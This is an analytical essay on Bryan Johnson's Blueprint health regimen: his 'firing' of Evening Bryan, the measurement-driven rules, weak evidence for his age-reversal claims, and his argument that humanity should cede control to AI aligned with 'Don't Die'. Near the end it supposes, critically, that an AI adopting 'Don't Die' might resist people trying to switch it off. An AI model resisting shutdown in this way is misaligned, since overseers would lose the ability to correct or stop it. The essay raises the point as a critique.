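# Bryan Johnson's Blueprint algorithm as a model for humans ceding decisions to AI

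## What is Blueprint, and why did Johnson "fire" his evening self?

Bryan Johnson is an American technology entrepreneur who since 2021 has lived by Blueprint, a set of measurement-based health rules that fix what and when he eats and when he sleeps. He calls the procedure behind the rules "the algorithm", using the word loosely for a cycle of measuring the body, consulting research, setting rules and measuring again. No single AI program runs the cycle. Blueprint is also the name of the consumer business that grew out of the regimen.

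Johnson thinks everybody will eventually let more capable computational systems run their affairs, and that he is doing so early and on a small scale. In *Bryan Johnson*, a 2024 episode of the podcast 20VC, he told Stebbings that "the human race is no longer qualified to manage our affairs". That is a very broad claim to draw from one man's body. By his own account, the idea began with a habit of eating brownies in the evening.

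Johnson grew up in a small Mormon community in Utah and founded Braintree, a payment-processing company, in 2007. Braintree bought the payment app Venmo in 2012, and PayPal bought the combined business in 2013 for roughly $800 million. Johnson's share was more than $300 million, according to TIME's 2023 profile *The Man Who Thinks He Can Live Forever*. He put $100 million into an investment fund, and in 2016 he founded Kernel, which makes a helmet that measures brain activity. He came to Blueprint from a company based on the idea that people know little about their own minds until they measure them.

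Johnson has kept changing the regimen. In 2021 he was taking about 20 supplements a day. Pringle (2023) reported in *Tech millionaire Bryan Johnson says firing brownie-wolfing 'Evening Bryan'* that by September 2023 Johnson was taking over 100. He also kept a strict daily schedule, waking at 4:30 a.m., exercising for about an hour, eating his last meal at 11 a.m. and falling asleep by 8:30 p.m. The regimen cost around $2 million a year.

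### Evening Bryan

Johnson says he fell into a depression in 2004 that lasted ten years, including the years when he built and sold Braintree. Medication and therapy did not help, and he was 50 pounds overweight. In September 2023 he described his evenings from those years at RAADfest (Revolution Against Aging and Death), a conference. According to Pringle's report of the talk, his only relief was the thought of the brownies in the refrigerator or some leftover cookies. Every day "7 p.m. Bryan would arrive", and Johnson knew they were about to finish a whole pan.

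Johnson knew what brownies do, saw the lapse coming and disapproved of it, but he ate them anyway. More information about nutrition would therefore have done little for him.

Then one night, "kind of jokingly", he said aloud, "Evening Bryan, you make my life miserable. You're fired." He describes this as the first step in changing his life. He then had to examine, in turn, how he behaved at 7 p.m., when he ate his last meal, what he ate then, his state of mind, and how he wound down before bed, a process he compares to peeling 20 layers off an onion.

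In *Bryan Johnson*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Johnson said that eating late weakens his self-control by disrupting his sleep. If he eats close to bedtime, his body is still digesting when he lies down, his resting heart rate stays up, and he loses deep sleep. That leaves him with less willpower, so he overeats close to bedtime again the next evening. He said he had spent years testing the time of his last meal in 15-minute steps. Eating it at about 8:30 in the morning left such a long gap before bed that his sleeping heart rate had recently fallen to 42 beats a minute.

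Johnson cited an internal Kernel study for the link between sleep and willpower. He and 13 coworkers performed four tasks over 13 sessions, covering reaction time, impulse control, short-term memory and a resting state, while he wore a prototype of the company's device and a second device tracked his sleep. His impulse control went up and down with his sleep. This evidence is thin because the participants were few and all worked at his firm, the firm had a device to promote, and a correlation doesn't show whether poor sleep weakens restraint or a stressful week worsens both.

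Still, the loop explains why one joke led to so many rules. If the failure at 7 p.m. really starts the night before, it is useless to tell Johnson to behave better once he is at the refrigerator. The causes lie earlier in the day, when he can still act on them. Erin Stewart's hostile July 2025 essay, *Bryan Johnson vs the death defenders*, misses this. Stewart (2025) writes that Johnson one day simply decided that he "wouldn't be sad or weak-willed anymore", although in his own account the decision was the smallest part of the episode.

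The story is older than Johnson's fame as a longevity enthusiast. In the 2021 interview, Fridman already refers to Johnson's blog post about having "fired" himself. His new eating hours also date back to at least 2021. On 30 March of that year, the head of WHOOP, a company that makes fitness wristbands, published notes on a conversation with him. According to the notes, Johnson was by then eating his final meal at about 9 a.m., some 13 hours before bed (Ahmed, 2021, *Kernel CEO Bryan Johnson on Technology to Measure the Brain*). Johnson therefore "fired" himself at the very start of Blueprint or shortly before it, and the RAADfest talk was a retelling.

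Johnson also tells the story in his book *Zeroism* and in an Instagram video. In the video, as EssentiallySports described it, Evening Bryan has a "daily shift" from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. and the tough job of deciding what and how much to eat. The story has obviously been polished in the retelling, and we have only Johnson's word for it. Its core is still easy to believe, because so many people have an evening self of their own. Fridman said in the interview that he too pigs out at night.

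### The demotion of the conscious mind

Johnson applied this lesson to his whole diet. "I fired my mind entirely from being responsible for constructing my diet," he told Fridman. He now based his shopping list on blood tests and other measures of his body's state, never on what he wanted to eat. He called this the demotion of the conscious mind, which he had put first all his life and which, he said, had led him astray.

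His reasons are partly autobiographical. He was born into a religion that was the only reality he knew, and later concluded that it was not real. During his depression he felt a hopelessness that was not real either. He then read behavioral psychology and learned that researchers have catalogued many biases (he says 188). He now assumes that whatever his conscious mind produces is "wrong upon landing", and that his task is to find out where and by how much.

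He brought the same attitude to his company, Kernel. When staff began guessing what people might use its brain-measuring helmet for, someone would call out "human intuition alert" and stop the discussion. Kernel preferred to get the devices to many people and see what they found.

Johnson's reasoning has a gap. Having twice been badly wrong about the nature of reality gives him grounds for humility, but he also used his own conscious mind to find those errors. He left his faith and learned to disbelieve his depression by thinking about them. He describes a mind that makes serious mistakes and sometimes corrects them, which is a weaker indictment than "wrong upon landing".

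On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised the related difficulty that Johnson still lives inside his conscious mind, so how he feels must count for something. Johnson agreed, and said he considers how he has felt over a week, a month or three months when deciding what to do. He refuses to act on how he feels in a single moment, such as when he is standing in front of the cereal at a grocery store and decides that today calls for a little fun. Over enough days the bad moods average out, so no single one determines what he does. This is much more moderate than firing his mind, and it is probably the best description of what he actually does.

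Johnson also describes his mind as several people. "I break myself out into different persons," he says in Farnam Street's *Bryan Johnson*, a 2024 podcast episode, and he decides which of them has authorization, and when. He gives the example of an alarm clock. The person who sets it at 10 p.m. wants to get up at 6 a.m., but the person who hears it at 6 a.m. wants a few more minutes. Unless somebody decides beforehand which of them is in charge, the present self always wins, at the expense of other selves who care more about the person's interests. Johnson found this discovery liberating. He told Thought Economics that "I felt ruled by myself" before he could tell the selves apart, but that he could now steer his own course.

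These two ideas are easy to confuse, and Johnson often conflates them. In the first, authority passes from a tired Johnson to a rested Johnson. In the second, it passes from his conscious mind to measurements and the rules that follow from them. The story of Evening Bryan supports only the first, since a rested Johnson can keep brownies out of a tired Johnson's reach without a blood panel. Supporting the second would require showing that following the measurements leads to better choices than a rested Johnson would make, and his behavior at 7 p.m. isn't evidence either way.

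### The autonomous self

Johnson wants to replace the old arrangement with what he calls the autonomous self, a person whose bodily upkeep is run by a system instead of by moment-to-moment choices. He learned to fly a few years before Blueprint became known, and was struck by how well the autopilot handled the plane. "I wondered, could I build an autopilot for me and my body," he told Fortune (2023). Open Source Blueprint's *Pillars & Principles*, an apparently unofficial summary of his ideas, describes a closed loop in which the body, with the help of scientific evidence, takes over authority for its own health. "Autonomous" is used here as in "autonomous vehicle", which is nearly the opposite of an older sense, in which an autonomous person governs himself by his own judgment.

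Johnson also applies the idea to money. When Fridman suggested that Bitcoin also demoted the conscious mind, Johnson accepted the comparison and called cryptocurrency a version of the autonomous self he was trying to build. He said existing money depends on people's decisions and on politics, while cryptocurrency is methodical and transparent. He admires both Blueprint and cryptocurrency because someone settles the procedure in advance and nobody's mood on the day can alter it.

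His second argument for it does not depend on distrust. In the same conversation he cited the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's idea that civilization advances as it extends "the number of important operations it can do without thinking about them". Johnson wants "an algorithm for perfect health that I never have to think about", and he wants it to work for anybody. The hours he spends on his diet leave him less time for Kernel and for the future of being human. In the future he pictured in 2021, nobody goes to the grocery store and decides what to eat, or reads scientific papers to work it out. Devices in and on the body assess what it needs and supply it.

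On this second argument, conscious attention is scarce and too valuable to use on groceries. On the first, the conscious mind is too unreliable to choose them. Both arguments support automating small decisions such as what to eat for breakfast, but they have different implications for larger ones. If attention is scarce, people should automate small decisions so they can think harder about large ones. If the mind is unreliable, the case for automating large decisions is even stronger, because its mistakes there can do the most damage.

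At a conference in July 2023, Johnson said that he had never been happier and that he pitied his earlier self, who was forever "searching for his next hit" (Fortune, 2023). He said the idea of a pizza or a doughnut now made him sick. Yet in an interview with Thought Economics from about the same time, he said he could not trust his own judgment in front of a pantry full of treats. Perhaps the craving is gone only as long as the pantry stays empty, in which case the system has kept Evening Bryan away from food more than it has cured him.

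### The business

The phrase soon became a slogan. Blueprint's first commercial product was an olive oil, which made up 15 percent of Johnson's daily diet. In 2023 it came in a black box with a red-lit photograph of him and the words "Build your autonomous self", and two 25-ounce bottles cost $75. Kate Tolo, his chief marketing officer, told TIME that they had sold out. The regimen is supposed to run a person's health without his choosing, but that depends on the measuring and the rules, which did not come with the oil.

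Johnson says he "stumbled into Blueprint becoming a company" after friends and family, and then their friends and families, asked for the protocol that he and his team had built. By July 2025 he was looking for a new chief executive and a chief technology officer to run the company. "My goal was never to sell nutrition," he wrote, in remarks that Fortune (2025) published, adding that he did not need the money. Problems with suppliers were taking up time he wanted for "Don't Die", his principle that continued existence comes first. He hoped to make it the fastest-growing ideology in history.

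In the autumn of 2026, Johnson still had more than one company. Blueprint sells protein powders, supplements and olive oil to consumers. Immortals, a separate company, offers a limited group of members personal longevity care for $75,000 to $1 million a year, according to *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (Mills, 2026). Johnson calls his longevity businesses successful, though their finances are not public. He admits to "very complicated emotions" about charging people at all, but says he needs the infrastructure to help them.

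He therefore sells what he advocates, and his reports of how well the system manages him also advertise it. He was rich before Blueprint, so money alone doesn't explain the project, but wanting to found an ideology gives him as much reason to present his own case well as selling olive oil does. He can be candid about this. When Mills asked him which longevity treatments were snake oil, he said "basically everything on social media". She pointed out that this included him, and he agreed, adding that most things don't work.

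Johnson told the RAADfest audience that people don't need to do what he does. Without spending anything, they could stop overeating, stop skipping sleep and exercise, and go to bed on time. This part of his advice comes straight from the Evening Bryan story.

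## How does the Blueprint algorithm decide, and does it decide better than he did?

Most of Blueprint's $2 million a year goes on tests, but people can stop overeating or go to bed on time without them. Johnson's case for obeying an algorithm depends on what the tests add to ordinary good habits.

### From blood test to shopping list

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Johnson said he tracked more than 200 biomarkers (measurable signs of the body's state) every 90 days. Each round included a full blood panel, a gut bacteria test, a search for foods that inflamed his body, and measures of hormones, neurotransmitters, micronutrients and DNA methylation (chemical tags on DNA whose pattern shifts with age). He then "let that data generate the shopping lists" and ate only the listed foods until the next round of measurements, when he revised the list. He used published research as a grounding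 but trusted his own results more, because a diet that suits the average study subject may not suit him.

According to a VICE profile, by early 2023 Johnson's team was drawing on more than 1,000 papers about health and longevity, which it ranked by their contribution to lifespan, and was testing him weekly.

The 90-day cycle was never strict. In the same 2021 interview, Johnson said that he measured himself all the time and that "I change my diet almost every day" in response to new test results or research. That is hard to reconcile with eating from a fixed list for three months. He probably kept the core of the diet and changed the details, since he ate the same vegetable pudding and nut pudding every morning and a third dish that varied.

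A blood test can show that Johnson has a high liver enzyme, but somebody still has to judge whether the reading matters, guess at the cause, choose a food or a pill, and decide what to do when the change that improves one number worsens another. Johnson likes to describe the process as a conversation in which he asks his liver how it is doing and it answers through its biomarkers, but this description leaves out those decisions.

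### The last meal of the day

Johnson's trials of mealtimes, in 15-minute steps, show the procedure at its best. He used his sleeping heart rate as a convenient measure, and it stayed at 42 beats per minute for two weeks when he ate at about 8:30 a.m., right after exercising on an empty stomach. That schedule also gave him his highest heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats, which tends to be higher in a rested body) and the most energy on waking. He therefore made 8:30 the rule, regardless of how hungry he felt at 7 p.m.

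This is a sensible way to answer that kind of question because he changed one thing, had a result by morning, could repeat the trial hundreds of times, and risked one bad night if he made a mistake. Feedback can be even quicker. In his 2024 interview with 20VC, he described injecting a new peptide before bed two nights earlier. He slept terribly, felt foggy and irritable all the next day, and readily suspected the peptide.

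However, Johnson's use of rapamycin makes the mealtime experiment harder to interpret. He had been taking the drug, an immunosuppressant that lengthens the lives of mice, since 2019, according to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment*, a reprint of a June 2026 Nature feature. He tried various doses and schedules, and later suspected the drug of raising his resting heart rate. If he adjusted the dose in the same months as he moved his meals, his heart rate reflected both changes.

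He also cared about things other than sleep. Early in Blueprint he ate a single meal a day, until his body fat fell below 3 percent and the team changed his diet to raise it. By 2023 he was finishing his last meal at around 11 a.m. He can't use a sleep tracker to decide how much body fat to give up for a lower heart rate.

### Who makes the decisions?

Johnson told 20VC, "I made an algorithm that takes better care of me than I can myself." He added that this was an "analog version", with no computer inside his body making the choices. He follows the protocol instead of his own wishes. TIME reported that he hands every decision about his body to a team of doctors, who use the data to set his regimen. VICE reported that the whole team had more than 30 doctors, clinicians and researchers.

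These people don't always agree, so the central step of the algorithm is a discussion among them. In Lifespan Research Institute's *Bryan Johnson And His Race Against Time*, an interview from about 2023, Johnson said that everyone stays calm and respectful when they differ, and called it "the typical process of trying to reconcile different opinions".

Johnson's own tastes also shape the rules. He eats exactly 1,977 calories a day, and when VICE asked why, the answer was that he was born in 1977, though the number happened to be close to the calorie cut he wanted. His teenage son wrote much of his workout. Johnson also insisted on staying vegan, apart from collagen. That diet, the calorie restriction and the daily exercise together lowered his testosterone so far that he had to wear a testosterone patch. A procedure that always followed the measurements would at least have led his team to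 reconsider the diet, but they kept it because he preferred it and treated the low testosterone instead.

"The algorithm decides" therefore combines three jobs: following the rules, writing them and choosing their purpose. Johnson has given up a good deal of freedom by following the rules. He can't order whatever he wants from a menu, and he calls lapses "infractions". He had counted about 75 of them by early 2023. He told the Lifespan Research Institute that he chooses wrongly every time he allows himself the slightest leeway.

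Johnson's doctors write most of the algorithm, though he takes part. His feelings still count at this stage, once he has averaged them over weeks or months. He also employs everyone else involved.

Johnson alone chose to pursue the lowest possible biological age instead of, say, strength in old age or long dinners with friends, and he didn't base that choice on a blood test. But his faith in measurement does push the goal toward what he can measure. He gave up meditation because he couldn't measure its effects, though it may have been doing him good, and took up breathing exercises that raised his heart rate variability.

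Software does less in Blueprint than the word "algorithm" suggests. Mills (2026) reported in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI* that Johnson had gathered 4.2 billion data points about himself in five years, or about 2.3 million a day, and that AI tools help him make sense of them. Testing 200 biomarkers every 90 days yields only about 800 results a year, so nearly all of the data must come from scans or devices that record continuously. Johnson says no human can master that much data, but he also says he would never trust his health to an AI. These remarks are barely compatible. If nobody can check the whole record, the doctors depend on software to pick out the patterns they discuss, which gives it some influence over the rules even though people write them.

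### What he has measured

Johnson's favorite evidence is his "biological age", an estimate of how worn his body is. An epigenetic clock is a formula that can estimate this from DNA methylation. By January 2022 he was claiming a world-record reduction of 5.1 years in seven months. A different clock, DunedinPACE, estimates how fast a person is aging. His score of 0.76 means about 277 days of aging per calendar year, which is why he jokes that he gets October, November and December free. An update in December 2022 gave 0.69.

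His organ "ages" come from a simpler calculation. The team takes a reading, finds the age group whose average matches it, and gives the organ that age. Johnson raised his maximum heart rate from 169 to 183 beats a minute, which lowered his heart's "age" from 60 to 37. His fitness may well have improved, but maximum heart rate is a poor measure of the state of his valves or arteries.

Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, told TIME in 2023 that "it's really impossible to understand the tools he's using to assess his age". He said his institute had proposed working together and never heard back. Johnson replied that he didn't remember ignoring the invitation and that the two had since exchanged friendly emails.

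Steve Horvath, who developed the best-known epigenetic clock, told the Lifespan Research Institute that he found the drop in Johnson's epigenetic age on first-generation clocks "very impressive", but that those clocks predict illness and death less well than second-generation ones. On PhenoAge, a second-generation clock, Johnson's improvement was much smaller. Horvath offered to reanalyze the data, and Johnson's team declined. At a scientific meeting, he then offered Johnson a free test on GrimAge, the clock he considers the best predictor of death. Johnson declined that too, and Horvath says he doesn't know why. Declining was odd for a man who calls himself potentially the most measured person in history and who, Fortune reported, challenged an audience in July 2023 to "prove me wrong with your data".

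Oliver Zolman, Johnson's lead doctor at the time, was more modest than his patient. He told Bloomberg in January 2023 that "we have not achieved any remarkable results" and claimed only small, reasonable ones (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

In March 2025, the New York Times published *How Blueprint Founder Bryan Johnson Sought Control Via Confidentiality Agreements*. Its reporters had seen charts of internal tests from January 2022 to February 2024, some of which showed his biological age rising by as much as 10 years. Johnson answered that such measurements vary with the test and other factors. He also said that the makers of a Netflix documentary had chosen to highlight the 5.1-year reduction, which came from an experiment in early 2023. That date is puzzling because he was already claiming a reduction of exactly that size a year earlier.

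He is probably right that the measurements fluctuate. The 10-year rise may be as unrepresentative as the 5.1-year fall. But if the results can vary that much, they can't support his claims of age reversal, and they are a poor guide for choosing treatments.

His ordinary results are harder to dispute. He lost about 60 pounds, runs faster, and sleeps extremely well according to his tracker. But Nir Barzilai, who directs aging research at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, met Johnson at a retreat in May 2023 and told TIME that he looked sick, pale, and worryingly short of fat. That is only an impression, and Barzilai's other objection is more serious.

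### One patient, a hundred treatments

Barzilai warned that some of Johnson's treatments work against one another, and said that doctors normally study one drug at a time, not the combined effect of more than 100 pills. Morgan Levine, an aging researcher at the biotech company Altos Labs, told VICE that with so many things measured at once, it is very hard to tell what causes what.

Suppose Johnson cuts his calories, starts exercising and adds 100 pills within a few months, and his cholesterol falls. The diet alone might account for the fall. One of the pills might even be raising his cholesterol, but if the diet lowers it by more, he would see a net fall and keep the pill. Nobody knows how his cholesterol would have moved without any of these changes. A clinical trial uses a control group to estimate that, and assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average in everything except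 the treatment.

Measuring more doesn't solve this problem, and it creates another. Researchers often treat a result as noteworthy if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. By that standard, about 10 of 200 biomarkers would appear to change after a treatment that did nothing.

Johnson concedes most of this. He told the Lifespan Research Institute that he doesn't isolate one variable at a time "because we are choosing to move faster". He also accepted his interviewer's summary of the working rule, which is to keep going as long as the readings improve or stay the same. A useless pill can pass that test indefinitely, which may help explain why his pills multiplied between 2021 and 2023, when he told TIME that his morning regimen was "what my body has asked for". By October 2026 he was down to 30 pills a day, so either his needs had changed or he had never needed most of the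 earlier pills.

An experiment on one person can be more rigorous than this. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who thinks Johnson's work is important, told the Lifespan Research Institute that he would prefer randomized crossover trials, even with one participant. In such a trial, somebody else might toss a coin each month to decide whether Johnson's capsules contained a drug or a placebo, and reveal the record only at the end. Church acknowledged that this would be hard to do with a protocol that keeps changing. The design would suit a sleep aid, whose effects come and go quickly, but not a treatment for aging, because Johnson can't relive the same decade without the treatment.

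The loop works badly for slower effects, as rapamycin shows. Johnson needed one night to judge the peptide, but he took rapamycin for about five years. He had skin infections, high blood sugar, abnormal blood fats and a raised resting heart rate. Changing the dose made no difference, and his team found no other cause, so he stopped taking the drug in September 2024. That was reasonable, but the case against rapamycin still rested on ruling out other causes.

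In 2026 Johnson's team told Nature that randomized trials remain the gold standard for testing single treatments, but that measuring one person is "the next frontier". Barzilai had softened a little by then. He said that "Science is not on n = 1" and that the things Johnson takes lack clinical evidence, but he granted that they make biological sense.

### The paying customers

Johnson had a chance to test Blueprint on a large group. In early 2024 the company recruited about 1,700 people for a study of its supplements and meals. The Times reported that Zolman and some other executives wanted to follow standard clinical procedures and choose participants at random. Johnson instead had customers pay more than $2,100 each to take part.

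According to internal documents that the Times reviewed, about 60 percent of participants had at least one side effect. Employees passed on complaints of vomiting, heartburn, nausea and bloating. Blood tests showed that some participants' testosterone had dropped and that some had become prediabetic. Longreads (2025) summarized the account of Neeley, a designer and initially enthusiastic participant, who described delivery failures, botched blood tests and confusion over the protocol. People familiar with Zolman's departure said he left the company that summer after raising concerns about the results, but Johnson gives another reason.

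Johnson had promised customers the results by the summer of 2024. In January 2025 he released favorable data on about 300 participants, fewer than a fifth of the total. He told the Times that the side effects were common to any food, drink or supplement, and that participants' readings had stayed in or moved into the normal range. The Week's *Inside the bizarre world of anti-ageing millionaire Bryan Johnson* (2025) reports that he publicly accused the paper of knowingly publishing false statements and said there had been no statistically significant change in testosterone.

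The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people would report a stomach upset over several months on any diet, and the Times couldn't establish how severe the effects were. Johnson's favorable data also lack a control group, and it is unclear how 300 people came to represent 1,700. The study his doctor wanted might have vindicated him, but he chose a design that couldn't and kept selling the supplements.

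### Better than which Johnson?

On 20VC, Stebbings asked Johnson how he knew the algorithm wasn't built on imperfect data. Johnson answered, "Could it be wrong? Yes. Is it wrong? Likely." But he said it was better than he and his old habits had been. As an example of those habits, he described an evening on the couch with two bags of potato chips, cookies and ice cream, watching a favorite show until three in the morning.

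He is surely right about that, but almost any set of rules would do better than Evening Bryan, including a page of standard advice from a family doctor. Levine's list for VICE was to exercise, eat lots of vegetables and not smoke. Nobody has compared the algorithm with a rested Johnson who followed that sort of advice, which would be the fair test. Johnson told the Lifespan Research Institute that eating less and sleeping well are probably the most effective parts of Blueprint. Both are old advice, though the measuring may have helped him stick to it.

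The treatments he has given up support the same conclusion. He infused his son's plasma in 2023 and saw no benefit for himself. He replaced his daily red wine with a pill, dropped his weekly acid peels and eventually gave up rapamycin. To his credit, he announces some of these failures himself, and a procedure that can discard its mistakes is better than one that can't. But each treatment was a rule while it lasted, and he followed the bad ones as faithfully as the good ones. In October 2026 he told Mills that "most things don't work", and those things included much of what he had done under the algorithm.

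The claim that the algorithm takes better care of Johnson than he can himself is probably true of the man who ate the brownies, but unproven for a rested and reasonably informed Johnson. The limited evidence suggests that most of the benefit came from firm rules about food and sleep, and that the exotic additions did little he could demonstrate. In 2026 he announced that he had been diagnosed with autoimmune gastritis, an incurable stomach disease, but the diagnosis by itself is not evidence for or against the regimen.

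On 30 July 2026, Johnson wrote on X that he wondered whether he had "taken this whole longevity thing too far" (TechSpot, *Longevity-obsessed millionaire Bryan Johnson wonders whether his bid to live forever*, 2026). It is hard to know how seriously to take this, because he calls his online presence "performance art" and was still following the regimen in October. By his own rule, one day's mood should count for little. But he could not have got that doubt from his 4.2 billion data points, because they can only show how close he is to the goal he picked.

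## How does Johnson argue from his own body to humanity and AI, and does the argument hold?

Johnson chose continued existence as the goal for his own body, and he recommends it to everybody else, AI included. Plenty of people keep to strict diets without concluding that the human race should stop running its own affairs. Johnson's reasons for going that far have changed little since 2021. Put in order, they are:

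1. Johnson harmed himself by his own choices. He overate, ate badly and made poor decisions, and he told 20VC in 2024 that a mind which does this to itself is "an inferior form of intelligence".
2. A system did better. Blueprint has "proven a competent system is better at managing me than a human can", he told TIME in 2023.
3. Humanity harms itself in the same way. "As a species, we're doing that to planet Earth," he said on 20VC, and people also do it to one another.
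4. Computational systems will outperform human judgment, because they will be faster and more efficient than human minds and will have more data.
5. People should therefore hand control to those systems, and they will, with AI aligned to Don't Die.

Blueprint's record gives only limited support to the claim that a system manages Johnson better than he manages himself, since it has clearly improved only on how he managed himself when he was eating brownies. Even if the claim is entirely true, he still has to show that a result from one man applies to eight billion people.

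### From organs to nations

Johnson connects his body to humanity and AI through what he calls goal alignment, which means getting many parties to serve compatible ends. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he described his biomarkers as "200 plus actors" whose opinions he asks before deciding what to eat, and called the result "goal alignment within Bryan". He then extended the idea beyond his body. Evolution used to design intelligence, he said, but people now design it themselves, and the cost of designing, making and distributing it is heading toward zero. He expected this to produce "trillions and trillions of agents" and to make reconciling their goals the main business of life. Each person would have to do this with his own organs, other people, the planet, bots and voice assistants. Johnson expected it to be the largest computational exercise in history.

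The step from Johnson's body to humanity is the weakest part of the argument. When Evening Bryan ate the brownies, the rested Johnson had to live with the effects the next morning, so eating them was a mistake by Johnson's own standards. When a country burns coal, the people who get cheap electricity and the people whose fields flood are often different people, and some of them are not yet born. Their interests can conflict even if nobody is weak-willed. A better algorithm could predict how burning coal would affect both groups, but it could not settle whose loss should count for more.

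A person's organs are also easier to align than nations because they all die when the person does. Even so, measurement didn't settle every conflict inside Johnson. When his vegan diet helped lower his testosterone, he kept the diet and wore a testosterone patch.

If people are as error-prone as Johnson thinks, that is a reason to distrust the AI they build as well as to want its help. In The Network State Podcast's *Bryan Johnson's Blueprint for Longevity* (2024), he said that people "commit the same errors thousands of times" and can't fix their biases, yet are using that same intelligence to build a new one. He had founded Kernel partly so that people could methodically improve their own intelligence while building AI.

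### The computational mesh

On 20VC, Johnson described the future as "a computational mesh of goal alignment". A protocol already decides what he eats. In the next stage, systems inside and outside his body would run "like a stock market", making transactions with his DNA and proteins without his awareness. Similar systems would keep all other people alive, look after the planet and run within AI. All of these systems would continually reconcile their goals, faster than any person could follow.

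Johnson doesn't explain how the reconciling would work. A stock market lets people who want different things trade, but it doesn't make them want the same thing, and some of them lose money. He brought up the mesh when Stebbings, the host, asked what would happen if one nation refused to go along and pressed the button. In the mesh every nation has already joined, so his answer doesn't address a nation that refuses.

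Johnson's more immediate example was Ozempic, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. When someone who can't stop overeating takes it, their hunger goes away and they lose weight. "It is an algorithm that changes your hunger profile," Johnson said. He added that he wouldn't take it himself, though by January 2025 he was taking a very small weekly dose for its possible effects on longevity.

The Ozempic example shows that people will welcome a technology that changes what they want if it gets them something they want more. But calling Ozempic an algorithm stretches the word to cover almost anything that reliably produces a result. Ozempic doesn't measure anything or weigh one goal against another. The patient decides to lose weight, a doctor sets the dose, and the patient still chooses what to eat, only with less appetite. The drug helps patients carry out a decision they have already made, which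 is very different from handing decisions over.

### Three claims in one

Johnson tends not to separate the claims that humans will hand decisions over to AI, that this would be good, and that Blueprint is evidence for it. Any of these could be true without the others.

He is most emphatic about inevitability. He challenged Stebbings to "Tell me where we won't inevitably do this," which leaves the burden of proof with everyone else. His own support is a thought experiment about the 25th century. He says people can see the present fairly clearly and can say a few general things about the distant future, but everything in between is fog. Someone looking back from the 25th century, he argues, could safely assume that computers got much better.

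That is reasonable if one also assumes, as he does, that nothing has wiped humanity out by then. But computers could improve without being put in charge. Whether people give up control depends on laws, wars, accidents and what voters will tolerate, all of which are hard to predict. Johnson himself told Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *How Not to Die in 2025* that "We cannot say anything intelligent about the future anymore," and compared people today to Homo erectus trying to imagine antibiotics. If that is so, he can't know that people will hand over control.

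In *Bryan Johnson*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Bankless, Johnson offered one forecast, that AI may have a "Chernobyl moment" that frightens the world into taking survival seriously. He expects people to respond by embracing Don't Die, but they might instead take powers away from AI, much as Italy gave up nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster.

Even if the handover to AI were inevitable, that would not make it good. Johnson should readily accept this, because he has spent years attacking the same inference about death. In his 2023 interview with Thought Economics, he marveled at people's "almost trance-like acceptance" that they will die. Yet in the same interview he predicted a world in which human choice will be "a mere memory" and said that "resistance may be futile", though he also wondered whether that world would be the height of liberty or "just a cage".

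### Don't Die as a goal for AI

Johnson's case that the handover would be good depends on what the AI systems are for, and his answer is Don't Die. In July 2023, the last of his four principles was "Don't underestimate aligning with AI", according to Fortune (2023). On 20VC the following year, it was to "align AI with don't die". In the earlier version, people adapt to AI, and TIME reported that he considered handing his body to an algorithm the ultimate form of human-AI "alignment". The later version nearly reverses this by having AI adapt to a human principle, which is much closer to what AI researchers mean by alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. It is also safer, because it gives people a standard for rejecting an AI system.

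Johnson proposes to get there by setting an example. If people stop killing themselves and one another, he said on Bankless, they will embody the philosophy for AI to learn. The idea has some basis, since developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. But an AI system can learn what people value without adopting those values as goals, and Johnson doesn't say how anyone would get it to adopt them.

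Johnson also thinks that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would arrive at the principle "Don't Die" by itself. He said that as soon as you become superintelligent, "your only enemy is entropy", so you try not to die. This should worry him more than it does, because an AI determined to keep itself running might resist people who try to switch it off. "Don't Die" covers both the AI's survival and people's survival, which are separate goals, without ranking them.

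Survival is a crude instruction, even for people. Before he drives, Johnson tells himself that "driving is the most dangerous thing we do", but he still drives. TIME described him driving home from the office at about 16 miles an hour. A system that put his survival above everything else would have stopped him from driving at all. Like everybody else, he accepts a small risk of death to get to work, and a system running his life would have to account for which risks he accepts and why.

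The hosts of Bankless had the same difficulty when Johnson asked them to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". One of them said it felt like jail. Johnson replied that the discomfort was the reason for the exercise, and that an open-minded person might try it for a month. But a person could tolerate a month of it because it would end.

### Is the algorithm an AI?

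Blueprint can be evidence for handing control to AI only if it resembles such a handover, and Stewart argues that it doesn't. She writes that superintelligence has no part in Johnson's regimen, because he and the team he pays use "human skills and his own discernment" to design a rigid routine, which he then follows. Some of her essay has dated quickly, such as her jibe that AI can't draw human hands, but this objection would stand however capable AI became, because it concerns who does the work in Blueprint.

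In 2025 Johnson often spoke as though the difference between his own case and humanity's hardly mattered. He told MIT Technology Review that it was in his interest to let the algorithm tell him what to eat and when to sleep, because it would make him happier. He immediately went on to predict that AI, which already completes people's texts, would "autocomplete our thoughts". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied in *Technology Review jumps the shark* that a man who had given himself over to an algorithm seemed a poor candidate to lead a resistance movement against AI. This criticism is partly mistaken, because Johnson wants to align AI more than to resist it. Marcus's complaint that Johnson has no real plan is fairer.

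In a July 2025 post that Fortune reproduced, Johnson wrote that he was consumed with a single thing, "how does the human race survive the rise of super intelligence". On Bankless that November, he said he had wanted to give his body's data to AI and simply follow the protocol that came back. He said Blueprint hoped to automate this whole process for its customers, but "we're not there yet". He was more tentative about society than he had been on 20VC, saying that maybe autonomous systems would run much more of it and maybe people would have less power over those systems.

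In October 2026, he told Mills, "I would never trust my health to an AI." He said AIs were in an in-between state, "brilliant and dumb", and made stupid mistakes all the time.

This can be reconciled with his earlier statements in two ways. The algorithm may never have been an AI, in which case he has always trusted doctors, research and rules, and still does. That would fit his remark on 20VC that he was living by an "analog version", and his search for a cure for his autoimmune disease with his concierge team. Or he may be waiting for better systems, and have said "never" loosely to mean "not yet". In 2023 he told Thought Economics that he would yield control to an algorithm "that proves to be superior", and he may not be convinced that today's AIs are. He does hope that AI will cure his disease or reverse his aging if he lives another 30 years.

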